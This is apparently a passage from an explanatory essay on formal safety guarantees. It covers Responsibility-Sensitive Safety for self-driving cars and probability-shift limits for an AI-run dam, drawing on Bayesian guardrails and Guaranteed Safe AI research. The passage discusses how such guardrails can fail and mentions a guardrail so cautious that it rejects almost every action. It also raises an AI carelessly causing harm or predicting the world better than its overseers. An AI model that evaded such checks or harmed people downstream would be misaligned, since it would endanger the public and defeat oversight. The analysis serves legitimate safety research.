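Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal safety specification for automated cars, requires a car never to *cause* an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it at the car technology company Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS doesn't require a car to avoid every accident, because a car with other cars on every side can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. The paper presents RSS as a mathematical version of the duty of care in negligence law.

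The best-known rule in RSS sets how far a car must stay behind the one in front. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up during its response time and only then begins to brake. The safe distance is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

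Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is half a second, and the values of a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If the front car could brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, a gap of 15 metres would be enough. But if the front car hit a wall and stopped instantly, the rear car would need 65 metres, so a car that kept the 40 metres could still crash. The guarantee therefore holds only if the assumptions about other drivers are correct.

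The rule uses only the cars' present speeds and positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid rules that nobody could check because of "butterfly effects", innocent-looking actions that much later lead to an accident for which the car is to blame. Under RSS, as long as the assumptions hold, a car at a safe distance can always brake in time to avoid hitting the car in front, so a verifier doesn't have to simulate the rest of the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the model prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

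In 2022 the engineering organization IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated cars make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front may brake. The standard doesn't set values for these assumptions or require developers to use RSS.

Critics have found gaps in RSS. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that RSS assigns blame by tracing an accident back to the time when the danger began. Once the model includes reaction delays, this time may differ for the two cars, and it is not obvious that every accident has one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS guarantees zero accidents only if every car follows it. RSS also has to distinguish assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that distinction depends on what a particular society accepts.

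RSS also ignores how a car's presence changes which accidents happen later. An automated car that slows down at a junction may delay a driver who hits a cyclist ten minutes later. Leaving out such accidents is reasonable because the delay doesn't make them more likely.

But RSS can also leave out accidents that a car does make more likely. Suppose an automated car brakes so timidly at green lights that human drivers rear-end it five more times per million trips. If the human drivers were following too closely, they are to blame for all five under RSS. A limit on the probability shift would count all five against the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that overly defensive driving confuses other people, but they treat this as a problem of usefulness, separate from the car's responsibility for accidents.

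### Small risks that add up

The dam's limit applies to one decision, but a system may make many. If it used its whole allowance of 2 in a million on 100 decisions a year, it would raise each person's yearly risk by 1 in 5,000, which means two extra deaths a year in the town.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a test of guardrails. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten options, any of which could "explode" and end the run. One guardrail was given the true probability of an explosion for each option and rejected any option whose probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 10%, runs still often ended in an explosion. If every choice carries exactly a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

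A yearly budget for each group would prevent this. If the budget is 5 in a million, the slow release uses 1.5 of it, including the margin for error. Once the budget is used up, the system may take only actions that raise nobody's risk. Whether a later reduction in risk should restore the budget is a moral question, since next month's campers may be different people. The baseline must also stay fixed. If each year's practice became the next year's baseline, the system could raise the risk by another 5 in a million every year.

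Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper likewise sets one threshold for each answer and another for the system's whole deployment. But a limit on the whole deployment covers only one system. If 20 dams stand above the same campsite and each has its own limit, the campers could face 20 times the intended increase in risk. A regulator would have to set a total limit for each exposed group and divide it among the dams.

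Adding up the separate shifts can also miss combined effects. Suppose a river carries 700 cubic metres of water a second and floods at 1,000, and two dams could each release another 200. Either release alone is harmless, so each dam's system calculates a shift of zero if it assumes that the other dam's gates stay shut. Together the releases would raise the flow to 1,100 and flood the valley, so someone has to check the joint plan.

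### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose the owners believe the dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in a given year. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is no higher, they would need about 300,000 combined years of operation at similar dams without a collapse.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cars. They put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours, and assume that society will want machines to be 1,000 times safer. They estimate that testing this would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a billion hours might not be enough, because a car that averaged one fatal accident in that time would have a 37% chance of completing the test without any.

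They also doubt that simulation can replace the driving. A simulator may predict accidents accurately for one version of the software and badly for the next if the new version sometimes confuses human drivers by doing something odd. The dam has the same problem, because past records only show how people downstream behaved when human operators opened the gates.

Engineers therefore usually estimate rare failures from more common ones. Dalrymple and colleagues cite fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of faults would cause an accident. If each of two gates fails to open once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But if a storm also cuts the power to both gates once in 10,000 attempts, they fail together about 101 times in a million. Assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 100.

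Limits on individual risk also don't distinguish many small accidents from one disaster. An extra 1 in a million risk of death for each person in the town could mean that single drownings become slightly more common, or that there is an extra 1 in a million chance of a collapse that kills everyone. A community may consider the collapse much worse. Dalrymple and colleagues mention *societal risk curves*, which limit how often accidents of each size may happen. The specification could add such a limit, such as allowing no decision to raise the chance of an accident with more than 100 deaths by more than 1 in ten million.

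### When several models are plausible

Experts may disagree about how the river behaves, and the data may not settle who is right. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model can therefore produce a *set* of probability distributions instead of one. The verifier can then check the specification under each.

The verifier must use the same model for both sides of the comparison. Suppose one model puts the riverbank risk at 5 in a million under the existing rule and 5.3 with the slow release, while another puts it at 30 and 31.5. The release adds 0.3 in a million under the first model and 1.5 under the second. But a verifier that subtracted the first model's baseline of 5 from the second model's 31.5 would get 26.5 and reject the action.

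Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling people without assigning probabilities to what they do. The verifier would have to consider every kind of behaviour in a permitted range, including campers who ignore the siren. This is a sensible precaution for people, but if the weather were treated the same way, the verifier could pair the release with a disastrous storm and the existing rule with a dry month, and every action would again look deadly. The model of the weather therefore needs probabilities, even if they are uncertain.

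Bengio and colleagues (2024) work out how cautious to be when one of several theories is correct but nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories could mean ignoring the correct one. Always following the most pessimistic theory avoids underestimating the danger, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. They propose following the most pessimistic theory that is still reasonably plausible given the data.

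To decide which theories are plausible enough, they rank them from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose four theories predict these shifts on the riverbank:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Shift per million |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 1 |
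| C | 8% | 1.5 |
| D | 2% | 40 |

The weighted average is about 1.5, within the limit of 2. With α at 5%, theory D is excluded and the largest remaining shift is 1.5, so the slow release passes. With α at 0.4%, theory D is still included and the release fails.

The choice of α depends on how reliable the guarantee has to be. Bengio and colleagues proved that the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in. If that starting probability was 10%, an α of 0.4% gives at least 95% reliability, while an α of 5% doesn't guarantee even 50%. They use the result to limit the total probability of harm, but it also applies to probability shifts, because when the true theory is on the list, the largest shift on the list is at least as large as the true one.

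In their test with the exploding options, a small α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. The open problems they list include excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating these probabilities for realistic models. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, but no model of a river and the people beside it is exactly true.

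### Harm after the time horizon

A 30-day horizon would miss the harm from a release that wears away the dam's foundations and makes a collapse more likely next year. But simulating ten years for every decision would be slow, and errors in the model would accumulate.

Because of mixing, the engineers don't have to simulate next year's storms, but they do have to consider things that change slowly, such as the foundations, the mud on the riverbed and the water left for the summer. The specification can set limits on their condition on day 30. For example, it might require the reservoir to be at least 60% full and the foundations to pass an inspection.

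This works only for slow effects that somebody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop operating. The time limit restricts how long an unnoticed danger can build up, though it can't undo harm that has already begun.

### Whether verification can work outside software

Some researchers think the whole approach is oversold. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and that we should be extremely sceptical of claims that it will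 soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, treats these as the two most substantive critiques.

The dam example supports part of their case. Comparing a shift with a limit takes only simple arithmetic, but the comparison's usefulness depends on the risks listed in the table. A proof that the system obeys the specification would not show that the system is safe if the engineers had forgotten that people camp on the riverbank.

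Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then challenge those assumptions. Someone who fishes below the dam could read the specification and point out that there are 200 campers in August, not 50.

They also consider the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible. They answer in part that the verifier can account for uncertainty about the model. In any case, a limit on probability shifts only requires the model to get the frequency of floods and the effects of opening the gates approximately right. That is much easier than predicting the right storm, though still difficult for the rarest floods.

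They also reply that many of the most worrying AI scenarios involve systems that reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This reply is reasonable for deliberate plots, although the AI may have such a model before its overseers do. It is weaker for careless harm, because a system that opens the gates too fast can drown the campers without predicting anything.

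Ammann's plan gives some evidence that verification works for software. In an earlier American research programme, verified components in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Verifying large systems has taken too much human effort, but Ammann expects AI to change that. However, these successes concern what a program does, which is much easier to describe than what a river and the people beside it will do.

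Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, replied under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. At the dam, they could install a mechanical limiter that keeps the gates from opening fast enough to raise the river by more than 20 centimetres an hour. They could check the limit with a model of the gates and the riverbed, without predicting the weather or understanding the AI. The fast release at night would then be impossible, whatever the AI decided. But the limiter could be fatal in an extreme storm, if opening the gates quickly were the only way to keep the dam from collapsing. To decide whether to allow an override, the engineers would again need to estimate how likely each danger is.
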